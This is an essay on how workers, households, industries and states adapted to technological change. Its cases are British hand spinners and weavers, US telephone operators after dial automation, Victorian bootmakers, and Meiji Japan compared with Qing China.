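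A hand-loom weaver's wife and children could find work in the mills more easily than he could. Tilly quotes a member of the later parliamentary commission on the weavers, who wrote that in most cases wives and children "contribute very materially to their own support". Their wages partly offset the fall in the household's income and let him stay at his loom. Timmins (1993), in *The Last Shift*, also uses family income, along with the type of fabric, to explain how some hand weavers kept working into the mid-Victorian period, well after Bythell's date for the trade's effective end.

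Newcomers kept arriving even when the pay was poor, partly because plain weaving was easy to learn. William Cunningham, an early economic historian, described in *The Industrial Revolution* how cloth weavers in Essex, Suffolk and Norfolk turned to silk after their industry moved to Yorkshire. Silk weaving was not hard to learn either, and it too became overcrowded. These weavers moved to the nearest trade that would take them, as people usually advise displaced workers to do, and helped to lower everyone's pay there.

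Employers still had reasons to use hand weavers. Cunningham mentions small orders and patterns that changed quickly with fashion, and adds that hand weavers of cheap goods earned so little that a machine would have saved their employers hardly anything. This is Allen's argument in reverse. High earnings had made a slow loom profitable around 1803, but a generation later very low earnings protected hand weaving from much faster looms. A count of jobs would have suggested that the trade was coping, even though it survived because its members were so poor.

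### What Parliament recommended

Weavers petitioned Parliament, struck against their employers and at times joined radical movements. Bythell concludes that none of this saved their place in the economy. A House of Commons select committee heard their evidence in 1834 and 1835 and supported a bill for minimum piece rates, but the House rejected it. The government then appointed a royal commission, which reported in 1841 against fixing wages. One commissioner, whom Cunningham quotes, wrote that the weaver's best friends would help him "transfer his labour to other channels of industry".

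The commission had a reasonable argument against minimum rates. Such rates would have helped weavers who still had work, but by Allen's reasoning they would also have made power looms more attractive to manufacturers. However, the commission's advice to change trades suited a weaver's children better than a weaver of fifty. Parliament set up no scheme to retrain or compensate weavers, though in 1809 it had awarded £10,000 to Cartwright, the power loom's inventor, after he complained that others had infringed his patents.

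Poor relief and private charity kept weavers from starving in the worst years. Bythell points out that this help was hard to organise because in many Lancashire villages most people were weavers and had become poor at the same time. Weavers who had been able to bargain over their prices and choose their own hours in good years now depended on ratepayers and donors, so they had lost standing as well as income.

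### The hand spinners

The spinning machines that created work for hand-loom weavers had already taken it from a much larger group, the hand spinners. Before mechanisation, one weaver could need yarn from as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette, and nearly all of them were women and children. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. That is almost three times the number of hand-loom weavers at their peak. Most spinners fitted the work around farm labour and housework, so there were fewer full-time jobs. Humphries and Schneider had earlier estimated the full-time equivalent in 1750 at more than 500,000.

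The first spinning jennies, which spun several threads at once, were small enough for a cottage, and women who had one earned more than before. The gain was brief because larger machines, driven by water and later by steam, moved spinning into mills. Between 1760 and 1830, output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold. Cotton spinners lost their work first, then wool and flax spinners. By 1851, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs the new machines had created, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed to find other work.

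Nobody collected unemployment figures at the time, so Schneider relied on more than 200 written sources. Arthur Young, who wrote about farming and toured England around 1770, found spinning in more than half the places for which he gave information, and work for women was widely available. In 1797 the social observer Frederick Eden still found only a handful of places where work was short or seasonal. But when the Poor Law Commission questioned parishes in the early 1830s, 34 per cent of the 1,563 that replied had little or irregular work for women, and another 14 per cent had none. Schneider also compared places that appear in both Young's tours and the commission's survey. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning around 1770, but none did by the 1830s, when half had little or irregular work for women.

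This is strong evidence that hand spinning disappeared, but weaker evidence of how much of the later unemployment the machines caused, because farms were also hiring fewer people, as Humphries and Schneider acknowledge. The people answering for a parish also had a reason to stress the lack of work, since the commission was asking why poor relief cost so much. Even so, respondents from several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

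The damage to a family's income depended on where it lived and who else in it could earn, as Schneider argued in a working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023). In Lancashire, a woman who stopped spinning could take up weaving, or her husband might earn more at the loom because yarn was plentiful. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk had no such way to replace her lost earnings. Mill spinners in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century, but the mills were far from most of the women who had lost their work. Allen describes labourers' families who, after losing the wife's earnings, ate potatoes and porridge instead of the white bread, beef and beer they had once expected.

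Women lost independence as well as income. Spinning had allowed some single women to support themselves, which is how "spinster" came to mean an unmarried woman, and it had given wives money of their own. In *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, Humphries and Schneider (2021) argue that women's work vanished before men's wages had risen substantially, so many families came to depend on one wage that could not support them. They are disputing the view of many historians that couples chose to rely on a single male earner once men's wages were high enough. Their timing is persuasive for the rural south, but some couples may have chosen this arrangement later in the century, when men earned more. Schneider reports that women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

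Allen explains the end of hand spinning as he does the end of hand weaving, arguing that a shortage of spinners raised their wages and made even crude machines worthwhile. Humphries and Schneider dispute this in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*. Their evidence suggests that spinners' wages did not rise during the eighteenth century, partly because the merchants who supplied the fibre could act together to keep them low. Allen replied in *Spinning their wheels* that his critics knew what women earned but not how many hours they had worked for it, and that much of their evidence on output came from schools and charities. The objection is serious because hourly pay determines whether a machine saves money. But it leaves the spinners' wages uncertain, and the idea that workers' prosperity leads to their replacement is better supported for weaving than for spinning.

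### Why people remember the smaller group

Spinners and their neighbours protested against spinning machines, and in the 1770s crowds destroyed some of the machines. A 1780 pamphlet proposed taxing machinery because it replaced workers. Parliament investigated complaints about spinning machines in Lancashire that year, but the government took no action. Humphries and Schneider think this was partly because cheap yarn was raising the earnings of male weavers. They observe that the hand-loom weaver became one of the "tragic heroes" of British economic history, while the hand spinner is missing from the story.

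Schneider offers several reasons why historians neglected the spinners. Women's work left fewer records because it was often part-time and spread over several employers. Some scholars assumed that women had given up paid work by choice, and quantitative historians overlooked a loss for which they had no ready-made statistics. Geography probably mattered too. The weavers were concentrated in Lancashire, where they could petition and riot together, and their decline took decades and was recorded in volumes of parliamentary evidence. The spinners were scattered across the country, and few people would have called a farm labourer's wife unemployed when she no longer spun.

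In the political debates of the time, the loss to hand spinners' families appeared as the poverty of farm labourers and the rising cost of poor relief, which many writers blamed on labourers having too many children. Cunningham thought the relief itself had helped to hide what was happening. A historian who starts from the trades that left petitions will therefore find the weavers easily but may miss the spinners, a group almost three times as large.

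### The trade, the household, the buyer and the industry

Both trades failed to adapt. Hand spinning disappeared as a significant source of income, and few hand weavers remained after a generation of falling pay. Households' fortunes varied more. A weaver's family with a daughter in the mill could get by on her wages as his earnings fell. The family had adapted, though the father was no longer the main earner and the daughter now worked hours set by a mill owner. Families in the southern counties had neither hand-loom weaving nor mill work to support them.

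People who bought cloth gained from both changes, but part of their gain came out of the weavers' pay. The extra 30 pence that weavers earned on each piece in the golden age had cost buyers about a penny a yard. When that premium disappeared, a weaver lost five shillings a week, while a buyer would hardly have noticed the saving on a single shirt. Buyers gained further as machines kept reducing the labour in each yard, and they kept that benefit long after the last hand weavers had died.

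The industry has the best claim to success. The economist James Bessen notes in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2015) that power looms eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose. Each yard took one-fiftieth of the labour it had before, so employment could grow only if output rose more than fiftyfold. Output grew that much because demand was elastic, meaning that a fall in price led to a more than proportionate rise in the quantity people bought. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) found the same pattern in American textiles, where jobs grew alongside productivity for a century or more. Eventually people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further automation reduced employment.

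Factory weaving jobs were bound to rise at first, however, because there had been almost none before the power loom. The result for Britain depends on whether the count includes people who worked at home. Schneider's figure of less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851 comes to at most about 210,000 factory jobs, compared with 700,000 people who had spun by hand in 1770. Counting only mill workers from 1800 shows a growing industry, but if the count starts in 1770 and includes women who spun at home, machine spinning employed fewer than a third as many people eighty years later.

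## Telephone operators: the displaced worker and the next generation

Wage figures for weaving don't show what happened to the weavers who left the trade. For American telephone operators, economists have traced individual women from one census to the next. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied both the women who were operators when their city's telephone service was automated and the girls who reached working age there afterwards. Automation harmed the first group but had little measurable effect on employment in the second, so whether we judge that society adapted depends on whether we follow the same women over time or compare successive generations of young women.

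In 1920 about 135,000 people worked as operators in the telephone industry, and 95 per cent of them were women. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, recruited mainly young, white, American-born women and hired no Black operators until after 1940. About 4 per cent of working women in that group were operators. As many as 40 per cent of operators left each year, so far more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

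### One city at a time

An operator connected a call by plugging a wire into a socket on a switchboard. A network of N telephones had N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so doubling the number of subscribers roughly quadrupled the number of connections. Switchboards became bottlenecks, and AT&T needed more and more operators. With mechanical switching, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to complete the circuit. AT&T's engineers began recommending the system for large cities in 1917 and expected it to cut the number of operators there by up to 80 per cent.

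Preparing an exchange for dial service took two or three years, but the change itself, known as a cutover, took a few minutes. By 1930 dial service covered 32 per cent of the telephones in AT&T's network, and by 1940 it covered 60 per cent. Managers of AT&T's regional companies decided when each exchange would change, so even similar towns changed years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not change until March 1939.

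These delays let researchers separate the effect of the machine from other changes in women's work. If the share of young women in work had fallen by three percentage points in Lawrence during the 1920s and by two in Lowell, the cutover would explain only the one-point difference, because Lowell's share fell by two points without a machine. Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison across 2,845 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 had a cutover before the 1940 census. They found the cutover dates by consulting an internal AT&T list and reviewing more than 26,000 newspaper pages.

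The method would mislead if AT&T had automated first where workers were scarce, because displaced operators would have found jobs easily there and automation would have looked harmless. Company records suggest that AT&T was responding mainly to the size of the network, and population predicts cutovers far better than any other city characteristic. Employment among young women had also followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the cutovers. The results did not change when Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for expected local job growth.

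### Following women who changed their names

Researchers usually link people across two censuses by matching name, birthplace and year of birth. This works poorly for women of the period, because most of them took their husband's surname. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a public genealogy site where people attach old records to their ancestors' pages. A descendant who knows whom her grandmother married can connect the entries under her maiden and married names, which a computer would treat as different women.

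Feigenbaum and Gross started with about 157,000 operators in the censuses of 1920 and 1930 and found 27,473, a little over one in six, in the census ten years later. Women who appear in a family tree may not be typical, so they reweighted the sample to match all operators on the traits the census recorded. This cannot correct for differences in traits the census did not record. However, women in cities with a cutover were no more or less likely to be linked than women elsewhere, so any bias should affect both sides of the comparison.

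For about three-quarters of the linked operators, they also found working women from the same neighbourhood who matched them in race, marital status and whether they had children, and were within five years of them in age. The estimate for incumbents is then a difference between two gaps:

effect = (operators − similar neighbours, in cities with a cutover) − (operators − similar neighbours, in cities without one)

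The neighbours matter because a local slump would have hurt them too. Subtracting their results leaves what happened to operators in particular.

### What the incumbents lost

The table gives the estimated effect of a cutover on women who were already operators, up to ten years later. The first three rows are in percentage points, and the last two cover only women who were still working.

| Outcome at the next census | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
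|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| In paid work | −4.2 | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before | +10.5 | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |
| Typical pay in her occupation | −5.4% | −5.9% | −6.4% | −4.0% |

The fall in employment is clearest among women who were over 25 at the first census. It is smaller for younger women, and could be due to chance in the strictest comparison, which is between each operator and her own matched neighbours. In that comparison, the fall in occupational pay is also uncertain for the oldest group.

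A cutover raised former operators' chance of having another job in the telephone industry by only one percentage point, and had no clear effect on their chance of running a private switchboard for a hotel, hospital or other employer. Some of the older women moved away from the converted cities.

Among women who kept working, operators in cities without a cutover ended the decade in occupations that paid about 8 per cent more than their neighbours' occupations. In cities with a cutover, the advantage was only about 2 per cent. The article's text describes a 5 per cent fall for exposed operators and an 8 per cent rise for the others, but its regression implies a total gap of only 5 or 6 per cent between the two groups. These figures are indirect, because the census did not record wages until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross gave each woman the median earnings of women in her occupation in 1940, so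 a former operator who became a badly paid typist is counted as earning the median typist's wage.

In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor reported on a small survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had work in other industries, including ten in shops and eight in offices. Many had spent time unemployed and earned less afterwards.

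### What the next generation found

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in the city immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover. Yet the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who were in work hardly changed. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.03 percentage points, although the lost operator jobs equalled 0.66 per cent of the group. These women were also no more likely to stay in school or marry.

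This near-zero estimate has a margin of error running from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so by the usual statistical standard the data do not quite rule out that none of the lost jobs was replaced. But that is unlikely, because among young women in work, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points while the share in secretarial and typing jobs rose by 0.5 and the share in restaurant work by 0.8.

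These jobs were not always as good as switchboard work. Women aged 21 to 25 often went into office work that paid about as well, and typical pay in their occupations barely changed. Those aged 16 to 20 shifted more towards restaurant work, and typical pay in their occupations fell by about 2 per cent. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages within occupations, but their data could not exclude changes of 10 per cent in either direction.

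They attribute the recovery to employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. They also argue that dial service could not have driven the recovery by making cities much richer, since telephone companies usually raised their charges after a cutover and the system saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Restaurant jobs did not spread into new industries in the same way, so the explanation is better supported for typists than for waitresses. Recovery also depended on the state of the economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after cutovers.

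### How a city recovers without the people it displaced

Everyone aged 16 to 25 in 1930 had been between 6 and 15 in 1920. No woman could belong to this age group in both censuses, so its employment rate could return to normal even if no displaced operator ever worked again. Young people enter the labour market every year without a trade to lose, and they go where employers are hiring. In a 2021 summary of their research, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross described local economies as continuing to absorb the steady stream of young workers. That is a fair description of what happened to young workers, but by 1930 the operators of 1920 were too old to be counted among them.

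The outcome looks even better when judged by the national count of jobs. The telephone industry had about 153,000 operators in 1940, fewer than in 1930 but more than in 1920, before most of the machines arrived. The network had grown, and callers still needed operators for long-distance calls and enquiries. But these jobs suited experienced workers, and the occupation largely closed to newcomers. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T had mainly recruited, fell from 69 per cent of operators in 1920 to 28 per cent in 1940.

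### Bootmakers who grew old in the trade

English bootmaking also changed from a craft into a factory industry, but over several decades. The economic historian Hillary Vipond used more than 170 million individual records from the complete British censuses of 1851 to 1911 to divide the industry by task. According to the abstract of her paper, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in April 2026, 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Yet established bootmakers seldom lost their work, and the old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

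In the newsletter Platypus Economics (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers explains that sewing machines adapted for leather let workers produce more than four times as much as they could by hand. Yet total employment fell only from about 220,000 in 1851 to 213,000 in 1911. Vipond told Wolfers that the slow pace of change had helped older workers reach the end of their careers, and he warns that AI could move too fast for this.

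The hand-loom weavers' decline also took decades, so pace cannot be the whole explanation. Vipond adds that demand for the old skills persisted. Recruitment probably mattered too, because newcomers kept crowding into weaving as its pay fell, while fewer and fewer young men competed with the older bootmakers.

Women in the industry seem to have fared worse. Vipond's preliminary results in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2020) suggested that the machines had put about 30,000 female bootmakers out of work. Many women had worked as binders, sewing the upper parts of boots by hand. After the sewing machine came into use in 1858, nearly every county lost 90 per cent of its binders. Most of the new machinists were also women, but they worked mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, while binders had lived all over England. In a count of women's jobs in the industry, a new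 machinist in Northampton would therefore offset a binder in another county who had lost her living.

### Linked records from other places

Other researchers have also found losses among displaced workers. In *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution* (2022, revised June 2026), Bengtsson, van Maarseveen and Poignant followed nineteenth-century Swedish ironworkers through linked censuses. Those who lost their jobs ended up in occupations that paid around 10 per cent less than the occupations of ironworkers who had not, although moving to another region reduced the loss. Hobijn and Kaplan (2024) used linked American censuses and found that as demand for middle-skilled factory work declined, older workers were more likely to turn to unskilled physical labour, while younger ones led the move into growing occupations. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*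 (2026), Autor, Chin and colleagues also found that new kinds of work go disproportionately to younger and better-educated people.

The closest modern parallel is the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used linked records to follow workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the affected areas more than made up for the jobs they had lost. Almost all of this recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Former factory workers contributed little to it, and on average they did not fully regain their lost earnings.

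This study also qualifies the result from the telephone exchanges. By 2019 the employment rate of the original factory workers had mostly caught up with that of similar workers elsewhere, which suggests that ten years may be too short to judge whether displaced people find work again. But many of the new jobs were in low-paying services. The areas also kept more of their older residents, so a smaller share of the population was working even though there were more jobs.

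### Modest losses, and no say in the decision

An optimist can fairly answer that most displaced operators coped. Of the 78 women in the 1933 survey, 51 (about two in three) had jobs a year later. A 5 per cent fall in occupational pay is also small compared with the hand-loom weavers' losses. Operators were luckier in their timing than the weavers, because office work was expanding. AT&T had also chosen them for clear handwriting, quick arithmetic and good manners, which other employers wanted too.

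But the averages include many women who would soon have left the switchboard anyway. Of the single women in the linked sample, 71 per cent married within ten years, and most wives of the period did not have paid jobs. For every hundred operators, a cutover left about nine fewer in the job at the next census, and about four fewer in any paid work. If the cutover affected their employment only by removing those nine jobs, nearly half of the women who would otherwise have stayed were out of paid work. A girl of nineteen who expected to leave when she married lost little, much less than a woman of thirty who had made the switchboard her career, one of the few then open to women.

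Neither woman had much say in this. Telephone managers chose the date, and company unions had replaced the operators' independent unions in the early 1920s. Most cities had a single telephone company, so an operator could not take her skill to a competitor. Telephone companies did ask local businesses to find jobs for the women they were dismissing. This help may have protected the women's living standards, but their prospects still depended on the company that had replaced them and on employers who had no obligation to them.

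## Japan and Qing China: nations judged by their independence

In the nineteenth century, countries with steamships, railways and modern guns sent fleets to demand trade or territory. Many of the governments they confronted had almost as little choice as telephone operators had about when their exchange changed to dial. The natural test of whether such a state adapted is its standing, above all whether it stayed independent. Japan passed this test. Qing China (1644–1912) survived but lost much of its independence, and most other states outside Europe and the Americas did not survive.

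### How many states failed

Historians often measure the failures by area. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the historian Daniel Headrick repeats an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914. Both figures come from a 1973 book by D. K. Fieldhouse. The economic historian Philip Hoffman checked them for *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* and found that Fieldhouse gave no source. Hoffman calculated a share of 83.0 to 84.4 per cent for 1914 and 36 to 51 per cent for 1800. The range for 1800 depends on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they actually controlled. If the 51 per cent figure is right, their share grew by about 33 percentage points, rather than the 49 implied by Fieldhouse's figures.

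These totals include Europe itself (8 per cent of the world's land), the Russian Empire and former colonies such as the United States, so they are a poor measure of how many societies lost their independence. In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), Hoffman named only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as having escaped by 1914. He omitted Siam and Ethiopia, which were also independent.

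The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts states instead of land. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. According to the publisher's summary of Fazal's book *State Death*, half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist.

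Even this understates the losses, because the usual lists of states leave out most of the places that Europeans conquered. The Correlates of War list, which political scientists commonly use, has 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219, according to a review of their *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books. Griffiths (2025) says in *Colonization* that there were more states in 1825 than there are today, and that their disappearance may be the "largest state extinction event in history".

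Their total depends on what counts as a state. Many of these states had vague borders and ruled through vassals with a good deal of autonomy, so a stricter definition would give a smaller number. The count has also grown as the search has widened, from 363 states since 1816 in version 1 of the dataset to 482 in version 2, which Butcher and Griffiths introduced in *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020).

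The shorter list's entry rule also creates survivorship bias, because it tends to exclude the states that were in most danger. A state generally qualified only if Britain and France had both sent it diplomats of at least the rank of chargé d'affaires. Fazal points out that the British signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened missions there, and that this slight often came before an invasion.

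A list of today's nations is also misleading because about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back. Some countries that look like survivors therefore spent decades under foreign rule. Korea is on every modern list, but Japan governed it from 1910 to 1945, and a Korean who was twenty at the annexation was fifty-five when Japanese rule ended.

### Japan from the treaties to the defeat of Russia

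Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, describe Japan in 1850 as a league of small states. The shogun, its most powerful lord, directly ruled only 15 per cent of the country. Some 260 local lords held most of the rest and had their own soldiers, taxes and laws. Japan had no national treasury or army.

In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports or risk war. In what historians call the unequal treaties, the shogun's government opened ports to several Western powers, gave up the right to set its own import tariffs and accepted extraterritoriality, which meant that foreigners in Japan answered to their own consuls rather than to Japanese courts. When the domains of Satsuma and Choshu attacked foreigners in the early 1860s, Western warships bombarded them. In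 1868 Satsuma and Choshu joined with two other domains to overthrow the shogunate in the name of the Meiji emperor.

Once in power, the rebels dropped their anti-foreign slogans and copied the West. They turned the domains into prefectures under a central government and, between 1871 and 1873, introduced a national currency, a new land tax, public schooling and conscription. They also hired foreign engineers, built railways and telegraph lines and opened a silk mill at Tomioka with French machinery. The shogunate had already begun to modernise the navy and had approved the first railway.

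Many Japanese hated the reforms. In 1873 and 1874 peasants rose against the land tax, the schools and conscription, and troops put them down brutally. In some prefectures people had heard rumors that officials were extracting blood and sending it along the new telegraph wires to foreigners who drank it.

Japan defeated China in 1894–95 and Russia, a European great power, in 1904–05, but it recovered its legal rights more slowly. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its consular courts, and extraterritoriality ended in 1899. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911, six years after it defeated Russia. Japan never died by Fazal's definition, but it was less than fully independent for half a century.

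Japan also used its new strength to end the independence of its neighbors, annexing the Ryukyu Kingdom (now Okinawa) in 1879 and Korea in 1910. Wages can rise in two countries at once, but a stronger army in one state threatens the state next door, so the region's governments could not all gain standing together.

### Arsenals and railways in Qing China

China seemed to begin in the better position. Its emperor governed 14 million square kilometres through a central bureaucracy whose members had passed competitive examinations. But Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42, took Hong Kong and opened Shanghai and other ports to foreign trade. A second war, against Britain and France, followed in 1856–60. In 1858, to avoid having to fight Russia at the same time, China gave up 600,000 square kilometres north of the Amur River. Meanwhile, the Taiping Rebellion was spreading through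 the south.

The Qing response, known as the Self-Strengthening Movement, lasted from 1861 to 1895. Officials opened language schools, translated Western technical books, founded military and naval academies, and set up arsenals, shipyards, mines and steamship companies. Provincial governors led much of this work, including the Jiangnan Arsenal and the Fuzhou Shipyard. They had no national budget to draw on, and the shipyard suffered because it had to raise money locally as it went along. The court kept the final say. It would not let provinces create new administrative bodies without its approval, and it quietly encouraged scholars to criticise governors who grew too prominent.

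In 1894 China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships heavier than anything in the Japanese navy, and it still lost. Hoffman would probably not be surprised, because he includes training, supply and administration in gunpowder technology, and compares studying weapons alone to studying computers while ignoring software. Japan had rebuilt its government, schools and taxes along with its navy, whereas China's self-strengthening was mostly limited to military equipment.

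Both the public and officials resisted machines. China's first working railway was a 14.5-kilometre line at Wusong, near Shanghai, which British merchants had built without permission. The government bought the line and dismantled it in 1877, amid local unrest, when it was only a year old. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, cites specialist studies showing that the Qing state blocked railways, mechanised cotton spinning and silk reeling because it feared losing power.

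Those refusals look like plain failures to adapt if the test is growth, but they are harder to judge if the test is standing, because deciding which foreign machines to admit is part of governing independently. Keeping out spinning mills also protected households that earned part of their living by hand spinning. China lost much of this choice in 1895, when the treaty that ended its war with Japan gave foreigners the right to open factories in the treaty ports. Under the same treaty, China ceded Taiwan to Japan and had to pay an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver, which helped fund Japan's next round of armaments.

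The two countries' recovery of their legal powers can be compared by date.

| | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign limits on import tariffs | 1858–1911 | 1842–1929 |
| British subjects exempt from local courts | 1858–1899 | 1843–1943 |
| Fall of the old regime | 1868 | 1912 |

The last row changes the verdict if we judge ruling houses instead of nations. The shogunate fell fifteen years after Perry arrived, while the Qing dynasty lasted seventy years after its first defeat by Britain. The Qing rulers were also right to see reform as dangerous. After the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, when foreign armies invaded the north, the court finally adopted reforms like Japan's, including elected provincial assemblies. When soldiers mutinied at Wuchang in 1911, those assemblies helped bring down the dynasty by declaring their provinces independent. China survived as a country after the dynasty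 fell, though it was badly weakened.

### Why the outcomes differed

The older explanation, that Japan's leaders were eager to learn from the West and China's were not, is partly true but doesn't explain why they differed. Reviewing Peer Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence*, an economic historian objected to the claim that the Japanese state "wanted to develop Japan", because individual officials all over Asia wanted the same for their countries. Li Hongzhang, a leading Chinese self-strengthener, was one such official.

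Koyama and colleagues put more weight on a country's size. Their model treats the country as a line of length χ, with an enemy at one end or both. An enemy does damage Λ at the frontier, and the damage falls by α with each unit of distance inland. The government's strength is M at its base and falls by β with each unit of distance from there. The government has to stop every enemy within a distance δ of the frontier or face a revolution. Strength has a fixed cost plus a cost that rises with the square of the strength.

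With a single enemy, the best place for the base is near the threatened frontier, which is why Chinese dynasties kept their capital and armies close to the northern steppe. With strong enemies at both ends, the base has to move towards the middle, and the strength it needs is:

M = (Λ left + Λ right)/2 + βχ/2 − (α + β)δ

The term βχ/2 grows with the length of the country. Suppose that each enemy does damage of 10 and that α, β and δ are all 1. A country of length 4 then needs a strength of 10, at a cost proportional to 100, and a country of length 20 needs 18, at a cost of 324. If two separate governments guarded one end each, each would need a strength of 9, for a combined cost of 162 in either country. Ignoring fixed charges, it is therefore cheaper for the short country to unite and for the long one to divide. This matches what happened under pressure from abroad, when Japan's domains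 gave way to a central government, while the Qing court handed money and armies to its provinces and then hesitated over how much more to give them.

Each country's size had also affected how much tax its government could collect. Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's little divergence*, argue that a ruler of a very large territory cannot watch his officials closely, so he keeps taxes low and government small to limit how much they can take from the public. On this view, the Qing state was already short of money and staff when the gunboats came.

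The model persuasively explains why pressure pushed the two countries in opposite directions, though Koyama and colleagues designed it with those two countries in mind. Size explains less about which states survived. Koyama and colleagues class Vietnam among the small states that lost their sovereignty, but it is almost as large in area as Japan. Headrick notes that attempts to copy Western technology failed more often than they succeeded, as in early nineteenth-century Egypt. Location also mattered. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to die, and Korea lay between Japan, China and Russia.

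Another explanation, which Nagar takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that rulers block useful technology because it may lead to their overthrow and nobody can credibly promise to look after them afterwards. Nagar thinks this fits Qing China well. In Japan, the rulers with most to lose had already fallen by 1868, before most of the reforms began. The men who replaced them came largely from the lower ranks of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, and had less reason to defend the old order. The explanation fits the dates, but it makes Japan's success depend on a civil war that the shogun might have won.

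### The end of the samurai

The old order had existed largely for the samurai, who with their families made up about one-twentieth of the population. Only they could hold most offices, and they received hereditary stipends of rice, paid by farmers' taxes. Samurai led the revolution of 1868, and within a decade they abolished their own class's privileges. The Association for Asian Studies' *The Importance of Entrepreneurship in Japan's Late Nineteenth-Century Meiji Industrial Transformation* observes that one might have expected them to protect their class.

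The Japanese government ended the samurai's monopoly of military service before it forced them to give up their stipends. It introduced conscription in 1873. That year it also began offering to buy out the stipends, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory, replacing the remaining stipends with bonds worth 174 million yen, nearly a third of the national income. Some recipients lost as much as 75 per cent of their yearly income. The government banned the wearing of swords in the same year. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, the state had an army that did not depend on them, and its largely conscript troops defeated the rebels. The rebel leader, Saigo Takamori, had been one of the chief commanders of the revolution nine years earlier.

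A state can therefore adapt by ceasing to serve the group it was run for. Its leaders need soldiers, administrators and revenue, and they have to satisfy whoever supplies these. In Japan, that had meant the samurai for more than two centuries. But a farmer's son could learn to use a rifle in months, and schools could train clerks from any class, so the government no longer had to pay hereditary warriors for either service. Japan became stronger partly because it stopped paying them. Judged by the country's independence, the transition was a success, even though the samurai lost their position.

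Individual samurai often did better than their class. Many became officials, police officers, teachers or army officers, and some put their bonds into new banks. Yamada describes the government's problem in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*. Stripping a powerful elite of its privileges risks a revolt, but buying the elite off with new privileges spoils the reform. Yamada calls Japan's solution "elite redeployment".

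The samurai also received partial compensation, which the English hand-loom weavers never did. They had arms, military training and friends in government, so the payment probably reflected the trouble they could cause more than any principle about what losers deserve.

### The women in the thread mills

Young women bore a different burden for Japan's independence. Raw silk, the country's largest export, earned much of the foreign money used to buy machinery and warships. Women did most of the work in the silk mills and the later cotton mills. At Tomioka in the 1870s many of the workers were samurai daughters, whom the government treated fairly well because it wanted them to teach the new methods elsewhere. Later mills recruited mainly from poor farming families. A recruiter typically paid the father an advance, and his daughter worked it off while living in a company dormitory that she often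 could not leave freely.

Cotton mills ran day and night, usually in two shifts of about twelve hours, and silk workers could work even longer in the busy season. Tuberculosis spread easily in the dormitories, and women who went home sick carried it to their villages. The government knew about these conditions, because its Ministry of Agriculture and Commerce published a detailed survey of them in 1903. Parliament passed a Factory Act in 1911, the year Japan regained control of its tariffs, but mill owners won a long delay, and the ban on night work for women took effect only in 1929.

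Decades later, some former silk workers told interviewers that they had eaten better at the mills than at home, and their wages helped families who had few other sources of cash. But the workers had very little power to change their conditions. An 1890 law barred women from political meetings, and women could not vote in national elections until after the Second World War.

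## Indian spinners and weavers: a people without control of its own policy

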